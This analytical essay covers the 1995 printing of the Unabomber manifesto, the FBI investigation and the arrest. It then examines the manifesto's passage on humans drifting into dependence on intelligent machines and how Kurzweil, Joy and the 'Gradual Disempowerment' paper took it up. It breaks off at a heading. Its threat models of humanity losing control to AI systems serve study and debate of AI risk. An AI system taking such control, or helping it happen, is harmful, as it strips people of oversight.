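# The publication of the Unabomber manifesto and its later use in writing about AI risk

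## How the manifesto came to be printed in 1995, and what came of it

"Industrial Society and Its Future", better known as the Unabomber manifesto, is an essay of about 35,000 words by the American mathematician Ted Kaczynski. It argues that modern technology destroys human freedom and that people should bring the industrial system down. Between 1978 and 1995, Kaczynski mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The Washington Post printed the essay on 19 September 1995 because its author, still unidentified, had threatened to kill again if it was not published. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have since returned many times to one short passage in it about people who come to depend on intelligent machines.

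Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate at the University of Michigan and taught mathematics at Berkeley until he resigned in 1969. From 1971 he lived near Lincoln, Montana, in a cabin without electricity or running water. The FBI named the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines, which the press turned into "Unabomber". Several targets were connected with computers, and two bombs went off in a computer science building at Berkeley, in 1982 and 1985. The indictment in the Department of Justice's *Theodore Kaczynski Indicted in Sacramento* (1996) covers the death of Hugh Scrutton, who was killed behind a Sacramento computer store in December 1985, and the injuries of David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist who opened a package in June 1993. The other two people Kaczynski killed were Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, in December 1994, and Gilbert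 Murray, the president of the California Forestry Association, in April 1995.

### The offer

For most of those years the bomber gave no reasons. In April 1995 he began writing letters signed "FC", for "Freedom Club", as though they came from a group. In one, to The New York Times, he offered to stop the killing in exchange for the publication of a long manuscript. Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the Times's publisher, answered that the paper "can't be held hostage by those who threaten violence", as The Washington Post (1995) reported, but he promised to look at the text and make a journalistic decision.

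The manuscript reached both newspapers at the end of June. McFadden (1995), in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand*, described the terms. One of the two papers had to print the full text within three months, by Sunday 24 September, and a follow-up message in each of the next three years. In return, FC would stop trying to kill people. FC did not offer to stop bombing, and reserved the right to commit sabotage that destroyed property without hurting anyone. Penthouse had volunteered to print the essay, but if it was the only publication to do so, FC would kill one more person.

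The FBI had few other leads, despite a $1 million reward, more than 20,000 calls from the public and at least 80 agents to follow them up. Its investigators thought the author had studied the history of science, or something close to it, around Chicago in the late 1970s. *FBI Asks College Professors If UNABOM Text Is Familiar* (Achenbach and Schwartz, 1995) reported that the FBI therefore gave copies of the manifesto to dozens of professors at the start of August, hoping that one would recognise a former student or colleague. But Kaczynski's field was mathematics, and he had left university life a decade before then. The FBI also thought the bomber was in his early forties and lived in Northern California, when Kaczynski was 53 and lived in Montana.

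On 2 August the Times and the Post each printed excerpts of about 3,000 words, less than a tenth of the manifesto. They had seven weeks left to decide whether to print the full text.

### Who decided, and on what ground

On Wednesday 13 September Sulzberger and Post publisher Donald Graham, with the executive editors of both papers, met Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh. Reno and Freeh recommended printing, and the publishers agreed. In their joint statement, which the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* quotes at length, the publishers gave only one reason, that the two officials had "recommended that we print this document for public safety reasons". The essay came out on Tuesday 19 September as a separate eight-page section in all 850,000 copies of the Post. The two papers split the estimated cost of $30,000 to $40,000.

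The publishers said they chose the Post because it had the machinery to put a separate section into a weekday edition, which the Times could do only on Sundays. Jerry Webb, a retired agent who worked on the case, gives another reason in *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*. He writes that the FBI suggested the Post because only four places in San Francisco sold it, so agents could watch who bought a copy. They did, and one agent followed a customer by train and bus to his front door, without result. Webb was writing some 21 years later and puts the publication a day late, but the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Praises Newspapers for Printing Unabomber's Tract* reported at the time that fewer than 20 copies a day reached the Bay Area and Sacramento. That fits the plan Webb describes, and both reasons may well be true.

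Two errors about these events are common, and the FBI's own centenary history, the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), helps both along.

Only the Post printed the full manifesto. The FBI's history says it appeared in both the Post and the Times, and Good Morning America repeats this. The confusion is understandable, because the Times ran excerpts in August, paid half the bill in September and had the whole essay on its website by May 1996.

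The second error is the claim that the government ordered or authorised the printing. The publishers did not need permission to print, and Freeh and Reno approved only a piece of advice. The FBI's history says they "approved the task force's recommendation to publish", which a reader can easily mistake for official permission. In August Terry Turchie, one of the heads of the UNABOM task force, had told Achenbach and Schwartz that the text was "not really ours to publish or make public". After publication, the FBI spokesman George Grotz described the bureau's part to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press as a "third-party counseling role" and added that "this was clearly a case where the Post had to decide" (*FBI said it counseled papers on publishing Unabomber's manifesto*, 1995). Sulzberger likewise said that the government "at no point ordered us to print or not to print it".

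The publishers may still have been under pressure. Stephen Isaacs, who taught ethics at Columbia's journalism school, complained that Reno and the FBI had put them in a "no-win situation", and it is hard to disagree. If they had refused to publish and another bomb had gone off, they would have gone against the Attorney General's advice. But by Webb's account the editors were very reluctant, and officials needed three meetings to persuade them. (The Post counted two meetings with Reno and Freeh.) That officials had to persuade them suggests they were free to refuse.

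The officials and the publishers also hoped for somewhat different things from publication. The publishers' case rested on the chance that FC would keep his word. Graham insisted that neither paper would have printed the essay for journalistic reasons, although Sulzberger had promised in April that the decision would be journalistic. Webb recalls that the overwhelming view among the agents was that a reader might recognise the writing. Jim Freeman, who led the task force, said publicly on the day of publication that the excerpts had already improved the quality of the tips and that the full text would help the investigation further. He named no specific tip, and McFadden's sources said the manuscript had so far led investigators to a series of false leads. The difference between these aims mattered to journalists such as John Seigenthaler, a former newspaper publisher who supported the decision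 with regret but said that helping to catch a killer would not have been a good enough reason by itself.

### The dispute over giving in

Sulzberger defended the decision by arguing that printing the essay had almost no downside. If the papers printed it and the killing stopped, that was "a pretty good deal", and if the killing went on, "what have you lost? The cost of newsprint?" On this reasoning, printing was the better choice whether or not the bomber kept his word.

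The reasoning holds only if printing has no other effects, and critics argued that it would have some. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist who had followed the case, called the decision "a gross mistake". He thought publication turned the bomber's fantasy about himself into reality, rewarded him for manipulating the editors and would do nothing to stop the bombs. Robert Blackmore, a retired professor of journalism, saw no guarantee that the bomber would not raise his demands. Others worried more about the next bomber than about this one. "Submission to blackmail only proves that it works," the Baton Rouge Advocate wrote in an editorial quoted in *Did the Unabomber Decision Set a Precedent?* (Harper, 1995).

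Sulzberger responded to the fear of a flood of copycats by telling his staff that newsrooms get threats all the time and print nothing. But this threat came from someone who had been bombing people for 17 years, and few imitators could match that. His reply is fair but uncomfortable, since it means that a bomber gets published once he has killed often enough for his threats to be believed.

A poll by the newspaper industry's association found editors equally divided over the decision to publish. President Clinton applauded the two papers. The columnist John Leo (1996), in *Not Publishing the Unabomber's Manifesto Would Produce Harmful Consequences*, thought the risk of more deaths outweighed journalistic principle, and pointed out that nobody had complained about the excerpts published in August. John Honderich, the publisher of The Toronto Star, told Maclean's (*Unabomber's Manifesto*, 1995)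 that the decision set "an awful precedent", but conceded that an editor who refused might have blood on his hands.

History gave neither side much help. Harper went through four earlier cases:

- In 1957 the New York Journal-American published writings by George Metesky, the city's "Mad Bomber". Someone recognised a phrase, and the police caught him.
- In 1974 the San Francisco Examiner printed what the kidnappers of Patty Hearst, its owner's daughter, demanded. They kept her.
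- In 1976 Croatian nationalists hijacked an airliner, and four newspapers printed their statement. The hijackers surrendered in Paris and released their hostages unharmed.
- In 1993 a Dallas radio station broadcast a message from David Koresh, the leader of the sect under siege at Waco, Texas. He let more than 20 children go. He then promised to surrender if the station played an hour-long sermon, and broke the promise after it did.

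Even the Croatian case supports printing less than it seems to. Howard Kurtz noted in the Post's front-page story on the manifesto that the hijackers gave up after an ultimatum from the authorities, so the newspapers may have had little to do with it. Three of the four cases also involved hostages, and the public could see within hours or days whether the other side had kept the bargain. With an anonymous bomber who had once gone six years between attacks, silence would be little evidence that he had kept his word. The closest match is the Metesky case, in which publication led to his identification and no promise was involved.

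### How the family identified him

The order of events was different from the one given in most short accounts and in the FBI's history, in which the Post printed the manifesto and David Kaczynski then read it and recognised his brother. The actual order bears on whether anyone needed to print the essay at all.

David's wife, Linda Patrik, was the first to suspect Ted. She was a philosophy professor at Union College in New York State and had never met her brother-in-law. She told MacLean and Pasco (1998) that she was on holiday in Paris in the summer of 1995 and read about the Unabomber every day in the Herald Tribune. The FBI had begun to release more details after FC threatened to blow up an airliner. They described a loner who was skilled at woodwork, hated technology and had lived in certain cities, all of which fitted Ted. When David joined her in Paris, she urged him to consider that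 the Unabomber might be his brother.

Two other sources date Patrik's or David's suspicion to before the printing. Totenberg (1996) reported in *Kaczynski*, for National Public Radio on 8 April 1996, five days after the arrest, that the family's lawyer, Tony Bisceglie, dated David's first suspicions to the previous summer. David Kaczynski (2016), in *My brother Ted, the Unabomber*, places the conversation with his wife a month before the Post published. All three accounts come from the family's side, but the family had no obvious reason to give too early a date, since that would only make the months they waited look longer. It is safe to say that Patrik suspected Ted before 19 September.

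David was not persuaded at first. In mid-October Patrik had a colleague download the manifesto from the internet, on the pretext that she wanted it for a course on environmental ethics. She says she knew at once that Ted had written it. David was disturbed but still unsure, and the couple spent a month comparing the text with Ted's old letters. Through a childhood friend of Patrik's, a private investigator, they found a retired FBI agent who could compare writing styles, and they took another month to decide whether to use him. David feared that even if Ted was innocent, he might shoot himself or one of the federal agents when they arrived. The couple had agreed to go to the FBI if the retired agent saw at least a 25 per cent chance that the same person had written the letters and the manifesto. Around New Year's Eve he put the chance at 40 to 60 per cent.

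Bisceglie approached the FBI early in 1996 with a 23-page essay that Ted had written in 1971. The FBI laboratory checked the typing against the manifesto and found no match. Molly Flynn, the first agent to read the essay, found its wording too similar to the manifesto's to ignore and pressed the task force to look at it. According to A&E's *Thirty Years Ago, Unabomber Ted Kaczynski Published the Manifesto*, one phrase that struck Turchie was "sphere of human freedom", which occurs in both texts. David and his mother later handed over more letters. The comparison of the writings and what agents had learned about the bombings and Kaczynski's life gave the FBI the basis for a search warrant.

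Agents arrested Kaczynski at his cabin on 3 April 1996. They found bomb components, a finished bomb, a carbon copy of the manifesto and some 40,000 handwritten journal pages. In January 1998 he pleaded guilty to avoid the death penalty, and the court sentenced him to life in prison without parole. He died in prison in June 2023.

### What the printing achieved, and what it cost

Patrik did not need the Post to suspect her brother-in-law, but she and David needed the text because every later step, from the letters to the analyst's report and the warrant, involved comparing Ted's writing with FC's. It is harder to say whether they needed all of it. Anyone could read the August excerpts, and Bisceglie mentioned similar "themes and phraseology" among the reasons for David's suspicion that summer. The full essay might also have leaked by another route, since the FBI had not restricted what its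 professors did with their copies. But the excerpts had been out for ten weeks without moving David to act, and he hesitated even with the full 35,000 words available. Printing the essay very probably led to the arrest, or at least made it happen much sooner.

The case offers much less evidence on whether such bargains hold. No bomb went off between September 1995 and the arrest, as FC had promised. But a bomb lay under his bed in the cabin, wrapped and apparently ready to post, and Webb is sure that it would have gone to another victim. Six and a half months is also a short test for a man with long gaps in his record, and the arrest came before the first of the yearly sequels fell due. Sulzberger's decision turned out well because publication helped identify the author, a benefit he had not counted. As an argument for yielding to threats, the case supports only the claim that publishing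 a long and distinctive text can expose an anonymous author if somebody who knows him has kept his letters. Two days after the arrest, media specialists made much the same distinction in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ethics of Journalism and Unabomber Case* (1996). Ed Fouhy of the Pew Center for Civic Journalism thought the decision had turned out well, but he and others still thought the precedent dangerous.

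Publication gave the manifesto an audience that nobody could take back. By ten past ten that evening, someone had put the text of the supplement on a web page at Western Michigan University and was sending the address to several mailing lists. One of them was Cypherpunks, whose members promoted cryptography as a defence of personal freedom. Within about two hours, Ray Cromwell (1995) replied in *Re: WWW: Unabomber Manifesto* that cryptography itself refuted the claim that technological society must keep removing freedoms, and that the essay was not worth three deaths. People who built and thought about computers were arguing with the manifesto on the day it appeared. The copy that reached Patrik a month later was also online.

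Gelernter, who lost part of his right hand to Kaczynski's bomb, judged the country's response to the crimes in *Unresolved Evil* (1998), an essay on the Washington Examiner's site. He wrote that "in police terms" it had succeeded, since the country had found the man and put him away, but that in moral terms, which he ranked higher, it had failed. As an example he gave a Harvard literature course that had assigned the Unabomber alongside Kant and Rousseau. He had no objection to reading bad men, but he objected that Kaczynski was on the list because of the bombs, when no serious person thought his ideas new or his essay well argued, and that the bombs had been meant to win him this kind of fame. Gelernter was judging the public response as a whole, including the plea bargain and the press, and gave no verdict in the essay on the decision to print the manifesto. The success and the failure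 he described are still hard to separate, because the manifesto both gave Kaczynski his readers and enabled his family to identify him.

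## The argument of the machine passage, and its weak points

Gelernter complained that Kaczynski's ideas were not new and that he argued them badly. Gelernter was largely right that the ideas were not new. It is less clear that Kaczynski argued badly in the few paragraphs on intelligent machines, whose argument can be judged without most of the manifesto.

### The manifesto's thesis and where it came from

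Kaczynski, writing as FC (1995), opens *Industrial Society and Its Future* with the claim that the Industrial Revolution has been a disaster for the human race. His main reason is psychological. He argues that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort, reaching at least some of them, and in most cases doing so with some autonomy. Industrial society provides food and shelter in return for little more than obedience, so people take up "surrogate activities", goals they adopt only to have something to work towards, as Emperor Hirohito did with marine biology. These leave most people dissatisfied, and Kaczynski blames the lack of a real power process for much of modern depression and anxiety. He thinks nobody can reform the system, because each new technology looks desirable by itself and people cannot do without it afterwards. He concludes that only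 a revolution against industrial technology as a whole could restore freedom.

Sean Fleming, a political theorist, traced these ideas through Kaczynski's papers. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) reported his finding that they came from three well-known academics: the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. In a later article, *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming writes that Kaczynski took his critique of technology mainly from Ellul, and the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities from Morris and Seligman.

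Fear of the machines themselves is older still. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces worries about self-reproducing and evolving machines to the Industrial Revolution in Britain, and discusses Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and the fiction of E. M. Forster. Reporters noticed the manifesto's machine passage at once. *Bomber Reveals His Complaints*, a Spokesman-Review news report of 30 June 1995, mentioned a future with humanity at the mercy of intelligent machines.

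### What paragraphs 172 to 175 argue

Kaczynski asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people can, so that no work needs human effort. People would then either let the machines make all their own decisions or keep control of them.

If the machines decide, he declines to guess how they would behave, and says only that the human race would be at their mercy. He expects the reply that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over all power. His answer is the drift into dependence, in which people never surrender and machines never seize control:

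1. Society and its problems become more complex, and machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions bring better results.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
4. At that stage the machines are in effective control.
5. People cannot just turn them off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

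Kaczynski hedges the early steps of his argument. He writes that people "might easily" drift into dependence on machines, and that a stage "may be reached" at which the necessary decisions are too complex for humans. He describes what happens after that stage without hedging.

If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski thinks a tiny elite will control the large systems, as he believes one already does. But the future elite will have better techniques for controlling everyone else and will no longer need their work. A ruthless elite may exterminate the masses. A humane one may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may look after them, meeting every physical need and providing a wholesome hobby for each person and "treatment" for anyone dissatisfied. These people would have to be engineered to remove or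 redirect their need for the power process. Kaczynski allows that they might be happy, but says they would have the status of domestic animals.

Paragraph 175 supposes that nobody manages to build artificial intelligence. Simpler machines still take over the simpler tasks, so a growing number of less able workers cannot find jobs. Those who can find jobs must be increasingly well trained, specialised and docile. Kaczynski therefore expects a bad outcome with or without artificial intelligence, but he describes the drift into dependence on machines only in the paragraphs that assume artificial intelligence is built.

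### A worked example

The drift is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose a power-grid operator makes 100 kinds of decision, such as when to start a reserve plant, and mistakes by staff cost $1 million a year for each kind. Software halves that cost, so the operator hands over ten kinds of decision each year, and each batch of ten saves another $5 million a year. Staff can still make a decision by hand for three years after handing it over. By then they have retired or forgotten how, and nobody has trained replacements.

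Suppose a fault could force the operator to switch all the software off for a month. Each kind of decision that nobody can make by hand would then cost $3 million in blackouts. The operator has $150 million to cover such a month. (The table leaves out the small cost of the extra human mistakes.)

| End of year | Kinds handed over | Kinds staff can still make by hand | Cost of a month without software |
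|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 100 | $0 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | $60 million |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | $90 million |
| 8 | 80 | 50 | $150 million |
| 9 | 90 | 40 | $180 million |
| 13 | 100 | 0 | $300 million |

In year nine, the consequences of switching off the machines become too severe to accept, even though staff still make some of the decisions themselves and the off switch works as well as it did on the first day.

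The managers' last chance to avoid this comes earlier than the table suggests. If they become alarmed at the end of year six and hand over no more work, a month without software would cost $90 million at that point, which they could easily cover. But people would keep losing the skills for the work most recently handed over, and three years later a month without software would cost $180 million. Unless the managers retrain people, they have to stop handing over work by the end of year five, when the danger still looks small.

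The operator can prevent this drift cheaply, however. If regular practice costs $100,000 a year for each kind of decision, maintaining every manual skill costs $10 million a year, a fifth of what the software eventually saves. The outcome depends on whether the operator keeps paying for practice that seems useless in every year without a fault.

### Does each step hold?

Kaczynski writes as though better results were enough to make people hand decisions to machines. Better results are a strong reason to delegate, but people also have reasons to keep some decisions for themselves. Few countries would abolish elections because software chose better ministers. The argument also depends on how results are measured. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) raises the worry that AI might help people optimise what they can measure in society at the expense of what they value. A grid operator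 can count blackouts, but it is much harder to measure how well a school educates its pupils or how fairly a court decides cases.

Competition makes the step much stronger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through small, apparently sensible decisions, and adds that those who refuse to rely on AI will fall behind competitors who do. The invented grid operator is under less pressure of this kind, because it probably has no local rival and a regulator can order it to keep its staff in practice. A trading firm would find it harder to keep its staff in practice if its rivals had all stopped paying for it.

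Kaczynski supplied this missing premise 21 years later, in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). The philosopher Moen (2018), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, summarises its argument that groups which restrain their use of technology lose out to groups that do not. People who burn only renewable fuel, for example, leave more oil and coal to their competitors. Kaczynski also argues in the book that small causes can have such large effects that no society can predict its own development for long, and that a society cannot control what it cannot predict. Moen accepts much of both points, agreeing that technological progress is an arms race and that its effects have always gone beyond what people predicted.

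The argument that delegation leads to helplessness conflates two problems. In the grid example, people lose a skill that others could learn again. The managers could take back ten kinds of decision at a time and retrain staff, provided someone still knew enough to teach them. Kaczynski has something worse in mind, a system so complicated that training would not help. People would then have to simplify the system before they could run it, with fewer connections and perhaps less electricity. Doing that overnight could be ruinous, but doing it over twenty years might only be expensive. "Suicide" is the right word only if everything is switched off at once.

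Engineers can build an off switch that halts a system within seconds, and a law can require one, but neither ensures that people can manage without the system for the following month. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* argues that if people notice failures only once AI is integral to running society, correcting them may be very costly or even impossible. A switch is still worth having because it can stop a sudden fault from spreading. Shutting the system off for an hour every month also gives staff practice working without it and shows them what they have forgotten. A switch that nobody has dared to use for years is a cause for concern, even if it works perfectly.

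Finally, Kaczynski considers only two outcomes, one in which machines decide everything and one in which an elite controls the machines. Control could instead be spread among many firms, governments and voters, or people could keep some kinds of decision and delegate others. The drift into dependence on machines that he describes also fits neither outcome well. In its most plausible form, officials still sign every order and could legally refuse, but they no longer understand what they are signing, so they have lost control in practice.

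In paragraph 176, Kaczynski allows for mixtures of his scenarios, such as a world in which machines do the important work and people shine each other's shoes. In paragraph 177, he concedes that his scenarios are not exhaustive, but adds that he can imagine no plausible one that is any better. Moen objects that Kaczynski gives no argument for so narrow a range of futures, and that such confidence is hard to reconcile with his later claim that societies cannot predict their own development.

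### Why the passage does not lead to revolution

After a few more forecasts, mostly about genetic engineering, Kaczynski concludes in paragraph 179 that it would be better to dump the whole system "and take the consequences". That conclusion needs three further claims: that every future in which industrial society survives is worse than its collapse, that reform cannot work, and that revolution can. The machine passage gives some support to the first claim by describing some bad futures, but none to the other two.

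Kaczynski argues for those elsewhere in the manifesto. He writes that laws and customs eventually break down, while a technology that people have restrained remains available. He also argues that revolution is easier than reform because it inspires more commitment. But if inventions outlast laws, they may well outlast a revolution too. To prevent that, Moen points out, the revolutionaries would presumably have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. They would also have to shut down industry in every country at about the same time, or the countries that kept it would gain the advantage.

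The drift into dependence on machines even counts against revolution, because if turning off the machines would amount to suicide, so would destroying the industrial system that runs them. Kaczynski's answer is to act soon, since the collapse will be worse the larger the system grows. But reform is also easiest early on, when people can still run things by hand and only need to stay in practice.

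Moen mainly objects to the values behind the call for revolution. He argues that Kaczynski counts the harms of technology and ignores its benefits, including a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. This is slightly too strong, since the manifesto's first paragraph concedes that people in "advanced" countries live much longer. But Kaczynski gives this benefit no weight afterwards. He says that "primitive man" can accept the risk of disease stoically, and Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not accept their own troubles in the same way. Kaczynski's only answer is that the harms of technology are imposed on people, whereas nobody is to blame for natural ones. That distinction might matter for deciding whom to blame, but he is supposed to be comparing how well people live.

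This objection weakens the case against the comfortable future, which Kaczynski condemns even though its inhabitants may be happy. A reader who does not put the power process above happiness has much less reason to dread that future. The argument that people could drift into dependence on machines still holds, because it relies on the benefits being real. In Kaczynski's account, people hand over decisions because the machines make better ones.

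Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that people choose technology because it widens their options. The manifesto's account of the car offers a reply. At first nobody had to own a car, and those who did could travel further and faster. Then cities spread out around the car until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops, and owning one became a necessity. Kelly has the better explanation of why people adopt a technology, but Kaczynski better explains why they may be unable to give it up. Kaczynski's account is still incomplete, because it counts the loss of the walk to work and leaves out the journeys that cars made possible.

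### The comparison with *Gradual Disempowerment*

Nearly thirty years after the manifesto, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argued that humanity could lose control of its future without AI systems coordinating to seize power. Like the manifesto, it describes people and institutions that follow sensible local incentives until they cannot go back. It makes competition central from the start, arguing that companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to companies that give it up.

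Kulveit and colleagues mainly add an explanation of why people have influence to lose. They think economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human work and cooperation. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work, every state could come to resemble these oil states.

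Kaczynski came close to this when he wrote that the masses would become superfluous. But he treated that as a danger only where a human elite stays in charge, and as separate from the drift. Kulveit and colleagues connect the two. They argue that people who are no longer needed lose the leverage they might have used to resist further delegation, whether the beneficiaries are a few owners or the AI systems themselves.

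Kulveit and colleagues also argue against relying on one institution to keep the others in line. If AI takes most jobs and the state shares out the proceeds, people keep their incomes, but the government no longer depends on their taxes and they depend on its payments. The same problem could affect the grid operator's regulator, which can require manual practice only as long as voters have the power to keep the regulator in place. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over, so the operator's staff might even leave early.

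Kulveit and colleagues propose very different remedies from Kaczynski's. They want to measure how much influence people are losing, require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenues and strengthen democratic institutions. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more people give up by obeying them, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, but they do not treat that as a reason to destroy industrial society. Their argument also doesn't depend on the power process, since they worry that people will lose the ability to shape their future and perhaps the means to survive.

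Both arguments depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment. Kaczynski did at least describe what he expected to happen if intelligent machines were never developed.

The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment* cites neither Kaczynski nor Ellul. It discusses more recent predecessors, including a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that describes how competitive pressure leads institutions to hand control to AI step by step. The resemblance to the manifesto is not evidence of borrowing, since anyone who thinks hard about delegation and competition could reach the same conclusion. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by contrast, quotes paragraph 173 of the manifesto at length.

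## How Kurzweil and Joy brought the passage into the debate on technological risk

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor of a machine that reads books aloud to blind people, brought the machine passage to a new audience in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In it, he predicts that computers will overtake human intelligence in the twenty-first century, and that people will merge with them and come close to immortality. Critics had complained that his first book neglected the dangers of technology, so he wrote more about those dangers in this one.

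### An argument without its author

Kurzweil printed paragraphs 172 to 174 without an introduction, under his own heading, "The New Luddite Challenge". (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) Kaczynski's name appears only at the end of the quotation, after the reader has turned the page. Authors often name their source at the end of a quotation, and the page break may have been an accident. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) delayed the name on purpose, quoting "one observer" at length before revealing that the observer was Kaczynski.

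Readers who meet the passage this way judge the reasoning before they know whose it is. When they learn who wrote it, those who agreed must either find a fault in the argument or admit that they agree with the Unabomber about something. This is a fair way to keep people from dismissing an argument because of its author, but the surprise also makes the passage memorable whether or not it is sound. The excerpt ends five paragraphs before Kaczynski concludes that people should dump the whole system, so readers could accept all of it without facing what he wanted them to do.

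In one of the book's dialogues, Kurzweil has Molly, an imaginary reader, say she is uncomfortable with Kaczynski "as a spokesperson" because he is a confessed murderer. Kurzweil says he is glad that Kaczynski is behind bars, but that terrorism survives because it is effective. Molly thinks it only discredits the terrorist's views. Kurzweil replies that people have more than one reaction at once, deciding that evil acts must come from an evil thesis but also supposing that a man who goes to such extremes must feel strongly, and that a more moderate version of his views might be legitimate.

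This may describe accurately how people react, but the second reaction is poor reasoning, because how strongly a bomber feels is not evidence that he is right. That reaction also supports Gelernter's complaint that Kaczynski had readers because of his bombs.

Kurzweil found Kaczynski's case about the dangers of industrialisation compelling, but his remedy "neither compelling nor feasible", according to *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence*, a March 1999 review in the Christian Science Monitor. He thought nobody would stop computer technology, because of economic competition and the benefits it brings "that we're never going to resist". He also pointed out that the number of Americans with jobs had grown from 12 million in 1870 (about a third of the population) to 126 million in 1998 (about two thirds).

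The job figures are better evidence against the original Luddites than against Kaczynski, who asks what happens once machines do everything better than people. Until then, workers who lose one job can move to work that machines still do badly. And if nobody can resist the benefits of computers, the drift into dependence becomes more likely.

### What Joy saw in the passage

Bill Joy was the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had earlier developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traces his alarm to a conference in autumn 1998. He was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from an earlier panel. Kurzweil thought people would become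 robots or fuse with them, and Searle replied that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and was taken aback to hear an inventor he respected describe them as a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book, and the machine passage troubled Joy most.

Joy reprinted the whole passage in *Wired*, and he too named its author only afterwards. He called Kaczynski's actions "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend Gelernter, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. In a note he agreed with Gelernter, who had written that he would have told the newspapers not to publish the manifesto. But Joy thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not refute his argument, and he admitted with some difficulty that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this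 single passage".

Joy began handing friends Kurzweil's book, letting them read the quotation and watching their reactions as they found out who had written it. He describes only one friend's answer in any detail. Over dinner in Los Angeles, Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about merging with robots. His answer would not reassure anyone worried by Kaczynski's passage on machines, in which people lose control by getting used to each step.

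Joy found more material to show his friends in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, who had founded a large robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec writes that when the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, mammals from the north wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. He expects superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push up prices until people could not afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

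Joy calls this "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument", but it mainly supports the argument's gloomy conclusion. In Moravec's account, people lose because robots outbid them, whether or not people have handed any decisions to machines. He also includes competition, which is missing from the machine passage and which Kaczynski added only in 2016. Moravec's comparison with marsupials is weaker, because marsupials did not own or tax their rivals. People might own and tax robots for as long as they kept enough political power to enforce their claims.

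### Joy's own argument

Most of Joy's essay is about a different worry, that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) could all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he writes, but "one bot can become many". If a device and its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 days. Nanotechnologists called the worst case "gray goo", in which self-copying machines spread out of control and destroy all other life.

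Joy also worried that the new technologies would let small groups and individuals cause mass destruction, because they would need only knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the ideas. Joy thought that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that this might make intelligent robots possible.

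Joy presents Kaczynski in the essay both as the source of an argument and as an example of the kind of person he feared. Joy writes, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist."

This is very different from the machine passage, where nobody attacks anyone. Joy blurs the difference by treating the passage as a case of unintended consequences, like antibiotic resistance. But resistance makes an antibiotic stop working, whereas Kaczynski's machines keep working well. Joy comes closest to describing the drift into dependence when he writes that "small, individually sensible advances" add up to great power and great danger.

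Joy was even further from Kaczynski on what to do. He thought the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, and he wanted to keep most of what followed from it. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected defensive shields. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system of tiny machines to protect the natural world, but Joy thought the machines might attack it instead.

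Joy modeled relinquishment on the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons and on the 1972 and 1993 treaties that followed, which banned biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would require inspections of company laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and that these would meet strong resistance. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

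The precedent is weaker than Joy makes it sound. The 1972 treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Joy was also asking for a bigger sacrifice, because the United States had given up a weapon it could do without, while he wanted companies to abandon research he expected to be enormously profitable.

### The replies

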